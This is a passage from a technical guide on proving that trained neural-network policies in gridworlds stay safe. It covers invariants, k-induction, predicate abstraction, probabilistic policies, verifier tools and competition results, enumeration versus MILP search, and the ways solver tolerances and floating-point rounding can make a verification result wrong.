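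The rectangle can also contain cells that the agent cannot reach. Suppose the agent starts at (0,0) or (1,1). It goes right from either cell, so after one step it is at (1,0) or (2,1). The smallest rectangle around these two cells also contains (1,1) and (2,0). From (2,0) the agent moves into the lava, so the next rectangle contains (3,0) and the method raises a false alarm. The unrolled problem is infeasible for the same start set, because it keeps track of which x goes with which y.

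One remedy is to handle each start cell separately. Another is to record the range of x − y along with the ranges of x and y. After the first step x − y is exactly 1, which excludes (2,0). A third is to unroll two steps at a time. From (0,0) and (1,1), two steps lead to (1,1) and (2,2). The rectangle around these two cells doesn't include any of the bottom row, and the agent never moves down, so the agent can't reach the lava after that.

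Sidrane and colleagues combine the approaches by computing one-step sets, which are quick to compute, most of the time and replacing the current set at chosen steps with a tighter one from an unrolled problem. For the pendulum, they did this at steps 10, 20 and 25, and the proof took 99 seconds. NNV, an existing tool that propagates sets, took 483 seconds and produced sets too loose to prove the property. With a larger pendulum network, one-step sets alone took under 4 minutes and failed, while the combined method took just under 12 minutes and succeeded. For the edges of each set, they use the bound the solver has proved rather than the best solution it has found, so that rounding can enlarge the set but not remove real states from it.

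Propagation covers many more steps than unrolling, if some looseness is acceptable. Chang and colleagues used it for 200 steps of MountainCar. They warn that policies with a few discrete actions tend to amplify the errors, which is a concern for gridworlds. A slightly oversized set may include a cell where the agent chooses a different action and ends up somewhere else.

### Invariants

To prove safety at every horizon without unrolling, the user can look for an invariant. This is a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside. If the invariant contains the start state and no lava, the agent never enters the lava.

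In the running example, the cells where x − y is 0 or 1 form such a set:

- If x − y is 0, the agent goes right. Unless it is at (3,3), this makes x − y equal to 1. At (3,3) it hits the wall and x − y stays 0.
- If x − y is 1, then y is at most 2, so there is room to go up. The agent does so, and x − y becomes 0.

The set contains (0,0) but not (3,0), where x − y is 3. This proves that an agent starting at (0,0) never touches the lava.

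For a trained network, the solver can do the checking. The user constrains the one-step problem so that the current state lies in the proposed set and the next state lies outside it. If the problem is infeasible for every action, the set is an invariant. Here the next state lies outside the set if x′ − y′ ≥ 2 or x′ − y′ ≤ −1. Only a move right from a cell where x − y is 1 could give x′ − y′ ≥ 2, but the agent goes up from those cells. Only a move up from a cell where x − y is 0 could give x′ − y′ ≤ −1, but the agent goes right from those cells. All the searches are therefore infeasible, and none needs more than one copy of the network.

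A failed check can suggest a better set. Suppose the user proposes every cell except the lava, which is the set of cells with x − y ≤ 2. The solver returns the move from (2,0) to (3,0), which is lava. The proposed set is therefore too large, although the agent may never reach (2,0). Lowering the limit to x − y ≤ 1 removes (2,0), and the check then succeeds. This invariant has 13 cells and covers far more starts than the two diagonals.

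The expression x − y works here as a barrier function, a concept from control theory. A barrier function assigns each state a number. This number is above some threshold in every unsafe state, and once it is at or below the threshold, it never rises above it. With a threshold of 1, x − y meets both conditions. Finding such a function for a larger world is hard, and researchers often train a second neural network to do it. Someone then has to verify that network too, so, as Marzari and colleagues point out, the method only moves the burden of verification.

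### k-induction

A proof by k-induction consists of two searches for a chosen number k, and the user doesn't have to invent a set. The base search looks for a violation in the first k − 1 steps from the start. The step search looks for k safe states in a row, beginning anywhere, followed by an unsafe one. If both are infeasible, the agent is safe forever, because the first k states are safe and every further state follows k safe ones.

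With k = 1, the step search in the running example returns (2,0), a safe cell from which the agent moves into the lava. With k = 2, the solver also has to find a safe cell from which the agent moves to (2,0). There is none, because the agent goes up at (1,0), so the step search is infeasible. The base search, which covers one step from (0,0), is also infeasible, so two copies of the network are enough to prove safety at every horizon.

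For a deterministic agent in a finite grid, there is always some k large enough to determine whether the agent can reach the lava. An agent that visits the same cell twice will repeat the same loop forever, so a run that reaches the lava cannot be longer than the number of cells. If chance is involved, the agent can leave a loop, and the user may need to require that all k states differ. The required k can still make the problem too large to solve.

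Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used k-induction on a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another. They checked for progress by requiring that, after k steps, either the distance to the target or the speed was lower than before. They measured both as sums of absolute values, which keeps the constraints piecewise linear. The first controller had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions they found counterexamples for every k they tried, including runs that moved steadily away from the target before turning round.

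They then retrained the controller with two layers of 20 ReLUs and a reward that encouraged direct approaches. They divided the state space into 25 regions and split those where the check timed out, which left 71 regions. The rule held in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half of the regions took less than 2 seconds to check, and the slowest took 4,296 seconds. The result proves that the spacecraft eventually starts to move towards its target, but not that it arrives, which would require a further property that they did not prove.

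The user can also find the flaw at (3,1), where the four-by-four agent pushes against the wall forever, with a progress rule that requires each move to reduce the number of steps left to (3,3). The one-step search for a violation then returns (3,1). If the user excludes that cell, the search is infeasible, so (3,1) is the only violation. Since (3,1) lies outside the invariant where x − y is 0 or 1, an agent that starts inside the invariant gets closer to the goal with every move and arrives within six moves.

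### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction groups states by which of a list of conditions they satisfy. The conditions are the predicates, and each group stands for all the states in it. For the running example, the conditions x − y ≥ 1, x − y ≥ 2 and x − y ≥ 3 produce four groups:

| Group | Number of cells | Groups the agent can move to |
|---|---|---|
| x − y ≤ 0 | 10 | the same group, or x − y = 1 |
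| x − y = 1 | 3 | x − y ≤ 0 |
| x − y = 2 | 2 | the same group, or the lava |
| x − y = 3 (lava) | 1 | not needed |

Each entry in the last column gives the result of a one-step search for a state in one group whose chosen action leads to a given group. The agent starts in the top group and can only move back and forth between the first two groups. It is safe because it cannot reach the lava group.

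The method raises false alarms when it groups cells using too few conditions. Without x − y ≥ 2, the cells (1,0) and (2,0) fall into the same group. The agent can enter this group through (1,0), and a move from (2,0) leads into the lava, so the groups seem to form a path from the start to the lava, even though no real run follows it. Counterexample-guided refinement finds such false paths and adds a condition that rules them out, here x − y ≥ 2. It repeats this until the solver finds a real violation or no path is left.

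Vinzent and colleagues applied predicate abstraction to policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs, choosing the conditions for the abstraction by hand. They tested it on Racetrack, the 8-puzzle, and block-stacking and transport tasks, where most of the actions could fail at random. The method rarely finished when they gave every one-step question directly to a general SMT solver. It became practical when they allowed fractional states, used a solver built for neural networks (Marabou), and branched on the fractional values.

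The benefit depended on the task. In the block-stacking tasks, the method proved the policies safe once it had all the conditions except those about the cost of moves. For an 8-puzzle policy, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the conditions distinguished every state, which left no groups. Running the policy on every reachable state took less than a second in Racetrack but ran out of memory on all the other tasks.

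Their experiments also showed that adding the policy can reduce the computation needed for verification. A fixed policy takes one action per state, so the model reaches fewer groups than it would if it had to follow every available action. With enough conditions, this reduction outweighed the extra work of analysing the network.

The 2024 successor by Vinzent and Hoffmann chooses the conditions automatically through refinement and lets the policy pick only from available actions. With four blocks and move costs ignored, proving the policies safe took 17, 31 and 214 seconds for the three network sizes. With six blocks, it took 22,756 seconds for the smallest network and 7,620 for the middle one, and the proof for the largest did not finish in 12 hours. Adding two blocks increased the proof time more than quadrupling the layer width did.

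### Uncertain dynamics

The solver can choose among several possible next states, as with the slippery ice in FrozenLake. For example, a guard may stay put or step to any neighbouring cell. The variables g and g′ mark the guard's cell before and after the step. For each cell f, g′(f) must not exceed the sum of g over f and its neighbours, and the g′ variables must sum to 1. Here the user has to declare the g′ variables as whole numbers, because nothing else in the model determines them.

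This freedom can invalidate a proof. Suppose the floor of the four-by-four grid is slippery, so that the agent sometimes moves right when it chose up, or up when it chose right. From (0,0) it goes right to (1,0), chooses up but slips right to (2,0), and then goes right into the lava. The unrolled search is now feasible at horizon 3, and the one-step check of the invariant x − y ≤ 1 fails at (1,0).

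If a slip happens with probability 0.1, this run has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.08, but the solver would return the same run if slips happened once in a million moves. Vinzent and colleagues removed the slippery road from Racetrack because any policy can crash if every action can fail. A compromise is to allow at most one or two slips in the whole run by limiting the sum of the slip variables. The result then holds for runs within that limit.

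The same idea covers rules that are too complicated for linear constraints. Sidrane and colleagues replace each curved function in the dynamics, such as a sine, with upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces, and let the solver use any value in between. The true value always lies in that range, so a proof for the model also holds for the original equations. A counterexample may depend on a value that the true function never takes, so the user has to replay it with the original equations. A proof for a model fitted to data has no such guarantee, because the fitted values can be too high or too low.

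### Probabilistic policies

The question is different for an agent that samples its actions from the softmax probabilities. In the running example, such an agent starts at (0,0) and reaches the lava if it draws right three times in a row. The probabilities of right at (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) are about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.62, so this happens in about 15 per cent of episodes.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper limit on the probability that such an agent reaches an unsafe state within k steps. They group the states and use MILP, extended to handle softmax, to find the lowest and highest probability of each action within a group. These bounds give an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. A standard algorithm then works backwards from step k, assuming the worst state in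 each group and the worst probability in each range. They prove that the true probability never exceeds the computed limit.

The limit's usefulness depends on how the cells are grouped. With every cell in its own group, the calculation gives the exact value of 0.15 for the running example. If (0,0) and (1,0) share a group, the calculation must allow for an agent that is already at (1,0), and the limit rises to about 0.24. This limit is still correct, but it is too high to show that the agent meets a requirement of at most 0.2 from (0,0), even though it does. Bacci and Parker found that simple groupings often give limits too high to be useful, so their method keeps splitting groups in which the probabilities vary widely.

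### Tool support

Most ready-made tools cover single decisions. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues classify only three of the methods they list as multi-step. One verifies learned Lyapunov functions, which play a similar role to barrier functions and can also show that a system settles at its target. The other two give probabilistic guarantees, one by monitoring the agent with barrier functions while it runs and the other by checking rules about the order of events.

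The survey lists Marabou and NNV as step-wise tools, but that label covers only what they offer on their own. Mandal and colleagues used Marabou for their k-induction proofs, and Sidrane and colleagues extended NNV to systems that move in discrete steps. WhiRL uses Marabou to search up to a fixed number of steps, and its second version adds k-induction. With OMLT and Pyomo, the user writes the loop over time steps and the induction checks by hand, as in the code above.

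These options are hard to compare because, as Marzari and colleagues note, multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. Users can still compare them on their own gridworld. The one-step check of a guessed invariant takes the least work to try, and each failed check returns a transition that helps improve the guess.

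## How large a problem exact search can solve, and when to enumerate instead

A gridworld has finitely many states, so a user could run the network on every state and check which actions it picks, instead of using a solver. This enumeration uses the original network, works with any activation function and finds every unsafe transition in one pass. It is the better method for a single agent in a fixed layout. The case for optimisation depends on how fast the number of states grows as agents are added.

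### Counting the states

Suppose the computer can run the network a million times a second. An ordinary desktop processor can probably reach that speed for a policy with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs, if the code passes states to the network in large batches. A policy of this size needs about 10,750 multiplications per state.

| Problem | Network evaluations | Time |
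|---|---|---|
| The four-by-four example | 16 | under a millisecond |
| 10 by 10 grid, four identical boxes | 376 million | 6 minutes |
| 10 by 10 grid, five identical boxes | 7.15 billion | 2 hours |
| 10 by 10 grid, six identical boxes | 112 billion | 31 hours |
| 10 by 10 grid, eight identical boxes | 17 trillion | 198 days |
| Every wall layout on a 6 by 6 grid | 2^36, or 69 billion | 19 hours |
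| Every wall layout on an 8 by 8 grid | 2^64, or 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years |

With five boxes, the agent can be in any of 100 cells, and there are 71.5 million ways to place the boxes in the other 99. The last two rows count one evaluation per layout. If the agent can also be in any free cell, the 6 by 6 case takes 14 days instead of 19 hours. A graphics processor might be a hundred times faster. The eight-box case would then take two days, but the 8 by 8 layouts would still take thousands of years.

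The user can often skip most of the states. If the rule forbids entering one lava cell, the agent can only break the rule from a neighbouring cell, and there are at most four. With five boxes, checking only the states where the agent is in one of those cells reduces the time from two hours to under five minutes.

Enumeration also makes it easy to answer questions about sequences of actions. Once the network has run on every state, the user can store the chosen actions and follow them from any starting state without running the network again. With four actions, each choice takes two bits, so the table for five boxes fits in 1.8 gigabytes.

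### Model checking of learned policies

Explicit-state model checking enumerates states systematically. It starts from the initial state, builds a graph of every state the agent can reach, and checks a property on that graph. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for trained policies by connecting reinforcement-learning code to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. For each state it reaches, the tool runs the network to get an action and adds only the states that action can lead to.

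The result includes exact probabilities. In a version of FrozenLake where the agent moves as intended only a third of the time, the trained policy fell into the water with probability 0.18. The approach uses no solver for linear constraints, so the network can have any architecture. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies it to agents that sample their actions.

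Following one policy can shrink the model a lot or hardly at all. The times below are for building the graph on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Environment | States with every action allowed | States under the policy | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | about 5 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 by 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 by 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s |
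| Collision avoidance, 12 by 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s, then the check failed |

In the collision environment, the agent must avoid two obstacles. The 10 by 10 grid has 100 cells, and its one million states equal 100 cubed, which suggests that the agent and the two obstacles can end up in any combination of cells. The policy still removed three quarters of the transitions, which made the 10 by 10 case fit in memory.

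These runs handled about 320 to 450 states a second, far below the million assumed above. This is presumably partly because COOL-MC queries the network through a callback for each state. It also has to record about 29 random outcomes per state. Gross and colleagues name model building as the bottleneck, and the check itself takes little time by comparison. At 320 states a second, the grid with five boxes would take more than eight months to enumerate. Anyone who plans to enumerate should therefore time a few thousand states in their own code before trusting an estimate.

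### Where optimisation does better

Optimisation can rule out many states without evaluating each one. Suppose a policy receives the wall layout of an 8 by 8 grid as 64 inputs, each 1 for a wall and 0 otherwise. If the network had no ReLUs, the logit margin of the unsafe action would be a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The worst layout would then have walls only where the weights are positive. Finding it would take 64 sign checks, while enumeration would take 2^64 evaluations.

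With ReLUs, each on-off pattern gives a different weighted sum. If 20 neurons are undecided, meaning each could be on or off, there are at most about a million patterns, and the solver can usually discard most of them. Each remaining pattern still leaves a problem with whole-number variables for the walls, so the search can still be slow. But the difficulty depends mainly on the number of undecided neurons, and adding a cell to the grid no longer automatically doubles the work.

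Many movable objects have the same effect as unknown walls. Continuous inputs, such as a battery level or a noisy distance sensor, favour optimisation even more, because an optimisation model covers the whole range with one variable, while enumeration can only sample it.

### Why exact search is slow

No known method is fast on every network. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also give us a fast way to solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

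Exact search can be hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard example of an NP-hard problem. Let a, b and c represent three cells, each with value 1 if the cell is a wall and 0 if it is free. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when b is a wall and the other two cells are free, and 0 for the other seven layouts. It therefore outputs 1 only when the layout breaks the rule "a is a wall, or b is free, or c is a wall". A network can have one such neuron for each of many rules and add up their outputs, so that the total is 0 exactly when the layout satisfies every rule. Deciding whether such a layout exists is the 3-SAT problem.

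The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has a benchmark built along these lines. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 random formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, each turned into a network with one hidden layer. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark also tests the verifiers for bugs.

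NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and networks of the same size can take very different amounts of time to verify. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks each have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, verifying the networks' ten properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per question.

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of activation patterns, but how many of them can occur depends on the number of inputs. When a network receives only x and y, each first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. Sixty-four lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions, so a first layer of 64 neurons can produce at most 2,081 of the 2^64 patterns. With 64 inputs, all 2^64 can occur. A solver can therefore handle a policy that sees only coordinates fairly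 easily, but enumeration also takes very little time for such a policy.

How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. ReluSplitter, a program behind another VNN-COMP benchmark, turns a network into one that is harder to verify but gives the same output as the original for every input. In the new network, neurons that were always on or always off have become undecided.

Loose limits L and U weaken the relaxation and leave more neurons undecided. If each decision has ten undecided neurons, there are about a thousand possible activation patterns for a single decision, but up to 2^100 when the policy is unrolled over ten steps.

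### What tighter bounds and better encodings have gained

The largest early gains came from tighter bounds. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues combined tight encodings with their staged bound tightening and found the smallest harmful changes to images two to three orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method. They could verify image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs. A gridworld policy of that size may still be out of reach, because their searches covered only small changes to one image, which leave most neurons fixed on or off, while a gridworld search covers every legal state.

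In 2021, Tsay and colleagues reported that their partition encoding, with only a few groups per neuron, outperformed the existing encodings.

Bound tightening still helps in newer tools. A procedure added in 2025 to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has led recent competitions, tightens the bounds inside the network during branch and bound. Its developers state in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying learned Lyapunov functions.

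Some striking recent results for embedded networks come from inexact methods. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2025) used Ipopt to compare the full-space form, which writes out every layer, with the gray-box form, which hides the network from the solver. All the networks had smooth activations such as tanh.

| Task | Network parameters | Every layer written out | Network hidden, processor only | Network hidden, with graphics processor |
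|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a digit image | 5 million | 11,536 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| Altering a digit image | 274 million | not run | 45 s | 3 s |
| Power-grid planning | 4 million | 8,858 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| Power-grid planning | 592 million | not run | 144 s | 3 s |

With every layer written out, the solver did not finish within five hours at 18 million parameters on the image task or at 68 million on the power-grid task. On the image task with 5 million parameters, the two forms describe the same network, but one run found a change of size 6.1 and the other found one of size 5.9, so at least one of these local searches did not find the smallest change.

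The number of 0-1 variables still limits exact models. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) uses the big-M encoding as its exact reference method and warns that this encoding can add thousands of such variables, which makes solving times rise sharply for deep networks. Newer work often changes the network instead of the solver. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) removes parts of a trained network, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) accounts for the relaxation during training.

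### Dedicated verifiers

A general MILP solver treats the network as an ordinary list of constraints. A dedicated verifier uses their layered structure to compute bounds without solving a linear program.

The main technique is linear bound propagation. For an undecided neuron with input z between L and U, the output h lies below the line U·(z − L)/(U − L) and above the line α·z, for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear bound in terms of the network's inputs. A linear function is easy to maximise over a box, because each input takes either its upper or lower limit.

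In the four-by-four example, the margin of right over up is 0.5 + 2·h2 − h1. Over the whole grid, the upper line for the second neuron gives h2 ≤ (x − y + 3)/3, and the lower line for the first gives h1 ≥ α·(x − y). Together they give

margin ≤ 2.5 + (2/3 − α)·(x − y).

The upper limit on the margin is 4.5 with α = 0, the same as interval arithmetic gives, and 3.5 with α = 1. With α = 2/3 the term in x − y disappears and the limit is 2.5, the same as the linear program gives for this expression. The true maximum is 1.5.

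α,β-CROWN tunes the values of α by gradient ascent. When branch and bound fixes a neuron as on or off, another set of adjustable numbers, the β values, brings that information into the same calculation. All of this consists of the kind of arithmetic that graphics processors do well, so the verifier can handle many branches at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports main-track results from the July 2026 competition, which had 13 entrants. The main track had 3,373 questions. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

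| Tool | Main method | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bound propagation with branch and bound | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | a mixture, including bound propagation and MILP | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | propagation of sets through the network | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | techniques from logic solvers, with bounds | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
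| SuperSimple | gradient search, then bound propagation without branching | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. If a policy is unsafe, a search that uses little compute will often find an unsafe transition, and the methods that use more compute are needed mostly to prove that there are none. Vibecheck came second, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

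These results don't measure the gap between dedicated verifiers and general MILP solvers, because no entrant relied on a MILP solver alone. They also don't show how α,β-CROWN compares with Marabou, which several of the multi-step studies used, because Marabou did not take part in the competition in 2025 or 2026. The two kinds of tool also overlap, since α,β-CROWN uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks, with limits L and U from its own bound propagation.

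Most of the competition's questions also differ from a gridworld search, since many concern small changes to one image. The closest match is the cersyve benchmark, which covers the whole state space of simple control tasks with two to six state variables. Its questions include whether a set of states is an invariant. Its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Cersyve builds the rules of the world into the network. A gridworld user could do the same, because ReLUs can express walls. On the four-by-four grid, a move right gives x′ = 3 − ReLU(2 − x), which adds 1 to x and stops at 3. The user can add the whole transition to the ONNX file as a few extra layers, and the verifier then only has to check whether the output is a forbidden cell.

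The query language, VNN-LIB, has also improved. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, allows more than one network per query and supports linear constraints between variables. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most of the benchmarks in the new format.

Whole-number inputs are still awkward to encode. In the 3-SAT benchmark, every input can take any value from 0 to 1, and half of the network only rejects values in between. A suitable test for an input w is w − ReLU(2w − 1), which is 0 only when w is 0 or 1. In Pyomo, the user can declare w as binary, so no extra neurons are needed.

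The general route also lets the user choose the objective and the rules of the world. With OMLT and Pyomo, the user can change one line to search for the violation with the fewest boxes or the one that needs the fewest slips. For a small policy in a complicated world, this convenience can matter more than speed.

### An order of attempts

Enumeration is the first thing to try. At a million evaluations a second, it can cover 43 billion states in twelve hours. If the world is too large for that, it often helps to check only the states from which a forbidden transition is possible, such as those where the agent is in one of the four cells next to the lava.

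If that is still too many, the next step is to shrink the network. The user can remove neurons that are always off without changing the policy, and can also merge neurons that are always on into the next layer, because they are linear. Pruning and retraining can shrink the network further, but they produce a different policy, so the agent must then use the new network. Mandal and colleagues did this with their spacecraft controller.

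Results on image classifiers suggest how network size and training affect verification time. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to be easy to verify, each checked on 10,000 questions by α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Despite this training, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. For one pair of networks, the wider version raised accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent but more than doubled the share of timeouts, from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. The networks trained to withstand changes four times as large timed out on only about 1.3 per cent of questions, but their accuracy was about 57 per cent. A gridworld policy may lose less performance because its task is simpler, but its reward is worth checking after such training.

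The next step is to tighten the bounds, which leaves the policy unchanged. One effective way is to run a separate search for each cell from which the agent could break the rule. The agent's position is then constant in each search, which narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it. With one lava cell this takes at most four searches, and they can run in parallel. The user could also compute the bounds L and U with auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, and enter them into the OMLT model.

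If the solver still hits its time limit, another tool may be worth trying. Switching from an open-source MILP solver to a commercial one takes almost no work in Pyomo. Switching to a dedicated verifier takes more, because the gridworld's rules have to be expressed as network layers or VNN-LIB constraints. A verifier is most promising for one-step questions with many undecided neurons and few whole-number inputs.

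The last resort is an incomplete search, which can find violations but cannot rule them out. One version allows fractional wall variables, follows the gradient of the logit margin for about a hundred steps, and rounds the result. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* describes a heuristic of this kind, which takes little more computation than running the network forwards and backwards. Rounding can change the agent's choice, so the user has to run the policy on the rounded layout to confirm any violation. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also uses gradients for large networks.

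Random sampling is simpler still, and it gives a statistical limit on how common violations are. If a million random layouts contain no violation, the user can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million layouts do. An 8 by 8 grid with 2^64 layouts could therefore still have about 55 trillion that contain a violation.

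## How the solver's answer can be wrong about the real agent

The solver works on an optimisation model, but a separate program moves the agent. The two can differ in their arithmetic, list of actions and rules for walls. Where they differ, an answer that is correct for the model can be wrong for the agent. Numerical errors in the solver can also make its answer wrong.

Replaying a false counterexample in the simulator shows that the real agent does nothing wrong there. A false "infeasible" is harder to catch because it is a claim about every legal state, and the solver returns no state to replay. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP* (2024) describes the same imbalance for MILP solvers in general, where it is easy to check that a solution satisfies the constraints, but checking that no better one exists means going through many nodes of the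 search tree. Users also usually hope for an infeasible result, so they have little reason to question it.

### Bounds that are too tight

The big-M encoding is exact only if each neuron's weighted input stays between L and U. Setting L and U to the smallest and largest inputs recorded while running the agent is a risky shortcut. In the running example, the normal run from (0,0) visits only cells where x − y is 0 or 1, so the recorded limits are 0 and 1 for z1, and −1 and 0 for z2.

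At (2,0), z2 is 1. The constraint h2 ≥ z2 requires h2 to be at least 1, while h2 ≤ U·d2 has become h2 ≤ 0. No value satisfies both, so the model no longer contains this state. With the lava at (3,0), the solver reports the search as infeasible, although the real agent still walks into the lava from (2,0). The recorded limits leave exactly the seven cells that the agent visited, so the apparent proof covers only what the test run had already covered.

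Limits can also become too tight in less obvious ways:

- **Old limits.** Excluding the lava cell (3,0) lowered the upper limit of z1 to 2. If the lava later moves elsewhere, (3,0) becomes an ordinary cell with z1 = 3, and a model that keeps the old limit leaves it out. A search for cells where the agent gets stuck would then miss (3,0), where it pushes against the wall forever.
- **Interrupted tightening.** A solver that maximises z2 may hit its time limit when the best value it has found is 0, at (1,0). The true maximum outside the lava is 1, at (2,0). The safe choice for U is the upper bound that the solver has proved, not the best value it has found.
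- **Mixed scales.** If the bounds file gives 0 and 1 for scaled coordinates but the model passes raw coordinates to the network, only the four cells with x and y at most 1 remain.

To detect such errors, the user can remove the choice constraint and solve again. The cell (2,0) is legal and a move right from it leads into the lava, so the problem should now be feasible. If it is still infeasible, something other than the policy's preference is excluding the cell. Gurobi and recent versions of SCIP can then look for an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that conflict but stop conflicting if the user removes any one. Here it would contain the agent's position and the limits of a single neuron, which shows where the mistake is.

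### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they have to accept small constraint violations. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* lists two default limits. The feasibility tolerance allows a constraint to be violated by up to 0.000001, and the integrality tolerance lets an integer variable differ from a whole number by up to 0.00001. Both are absolute, so they don't scale with the quantities in the model.

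The integrality tolerance can make the solver's answer wrong when M is large. Suppose the user sets L and U to −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 for every neuron instead of computing limits. If d is 0.00001, the solver treats it as 0 and the neuron counts as off, but the constraint h ≤ U·d still allows the neuron to output up to 10. This kind of leak is called a trickle flow in Gurobi's documentation for *IntegralityFocus*.

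With the lava at (2,0), the search should be infeasible because the action "right" scores 0.5 less than "up" at (1,0). But the two scores become equal if h2 rises from 0 to 0.25. With U = 1,000,000, this takes a d2 of only 0.00000025, so the solver may return (1,0) as a counterexample. It may also miss this solution, because Gurobi doesn't specifically search for solutions that exist only within the tolerances. The false alarm can therefore appear with one setting and disappear with another.

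The best remedy is to tighten the big-M limit, U. The leak is at most U times the integrality tolerance, so it is at most 0.01 for U = 1,000 and 0.00002 for the correct limit of 2. In this search, any U below about 25,000 is small enough. For a larger network, the user can multiply each neuron's limit by the tolerance and by the weights that follow, then compare the result with the relevant logit margins.

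Another option is to reduce the tolerance itself. According to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, the lowest setting is 0.000000001, which would reduce the leak for U = 1,000,000 to 0.001 but may slow the solver considerably. According to AIMMS's *Integrality*, a page on the same setting, Gurobi may falsely report that a problem is infeasible if the tolerance is too small. Replay would not catch this error, although it does catch the one caused by the leak. Indicator or SOS constraints, which avoid M, can be more accurate but often take longer to solve.

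Rescaling helps when the numbers are too small or too large. If a policy's logits were a million times smaller than in the running example, the logits at (1,0) would be 0.0000005 for right and 0.000001 for up. The choice constraint for right would fail by only 0.0000005, which is within the feasibility tolerance, so the solver could accept the wrong action. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by a million fixes this without changing the greedy choice. Rescaling a single hidden neuron doesn't reduce the effect of the leak through d on the logits. Dividing the neuron's incoming weights and constant by 100 makes the leak 100 times smaller, but its outgoing weights must then be 100 times larger, which cancels the reduction.

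Bad scaling can also make the solver report a feasible problem as infeasible. Gurobi shows this by randomly rescaling the variables of a test problem that has a solution. With factors of up to ten million, the solver still found the right optimum, although it issued more and more warnings. With factors of up to 100 million, it stopped after 0.01 seconds and reported "Infeasible or unbounded". The log contained a warning about the wide range of coefficients, which is a good reason to distrust an infeasible result. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

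### Floating-point arithmetic

The deployed network rounds too. It usually uses single precision, with about seven significant digits, while solvers use double precision, with about sixteen. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 2020 if a program cancels the two large terms first, but 0 if it adds from left to right, because 2020 is too small to change 10^20.

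In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether such differences can make a verified result wrong. They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR10 and checked them with MIPVerify and Gurobi. They reduced each image's brightness until the verifier could only just verify that no change within a small allowed range would alter the classification. They then took the change in that range that came closest to altering the classification and added tiny random adjustments. They ran the classifiers with five versions of PyTorch's convolution code, some for CPUs and some for GPUs.

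Jia and Rinard tested five versions on 32 images from each of two datasets, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. Every version had some failures, and a fast graphics-processor method with larger rounding errors had the most, with 32. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, avoided such failures on the borderline images because its bounds were too loose to certify any of them, though it had certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images.

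These failures lie very close to a decision boundary. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network that causes much larger failures. It contains a neuron that computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is at least 2^54. The exact result is 1, but rounding can make it 0, which hides one of the network's two classes from the solver. They tried 500 values of another weight with 17 values of ω. Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK reported "infeasible" every time, although a violation existed.

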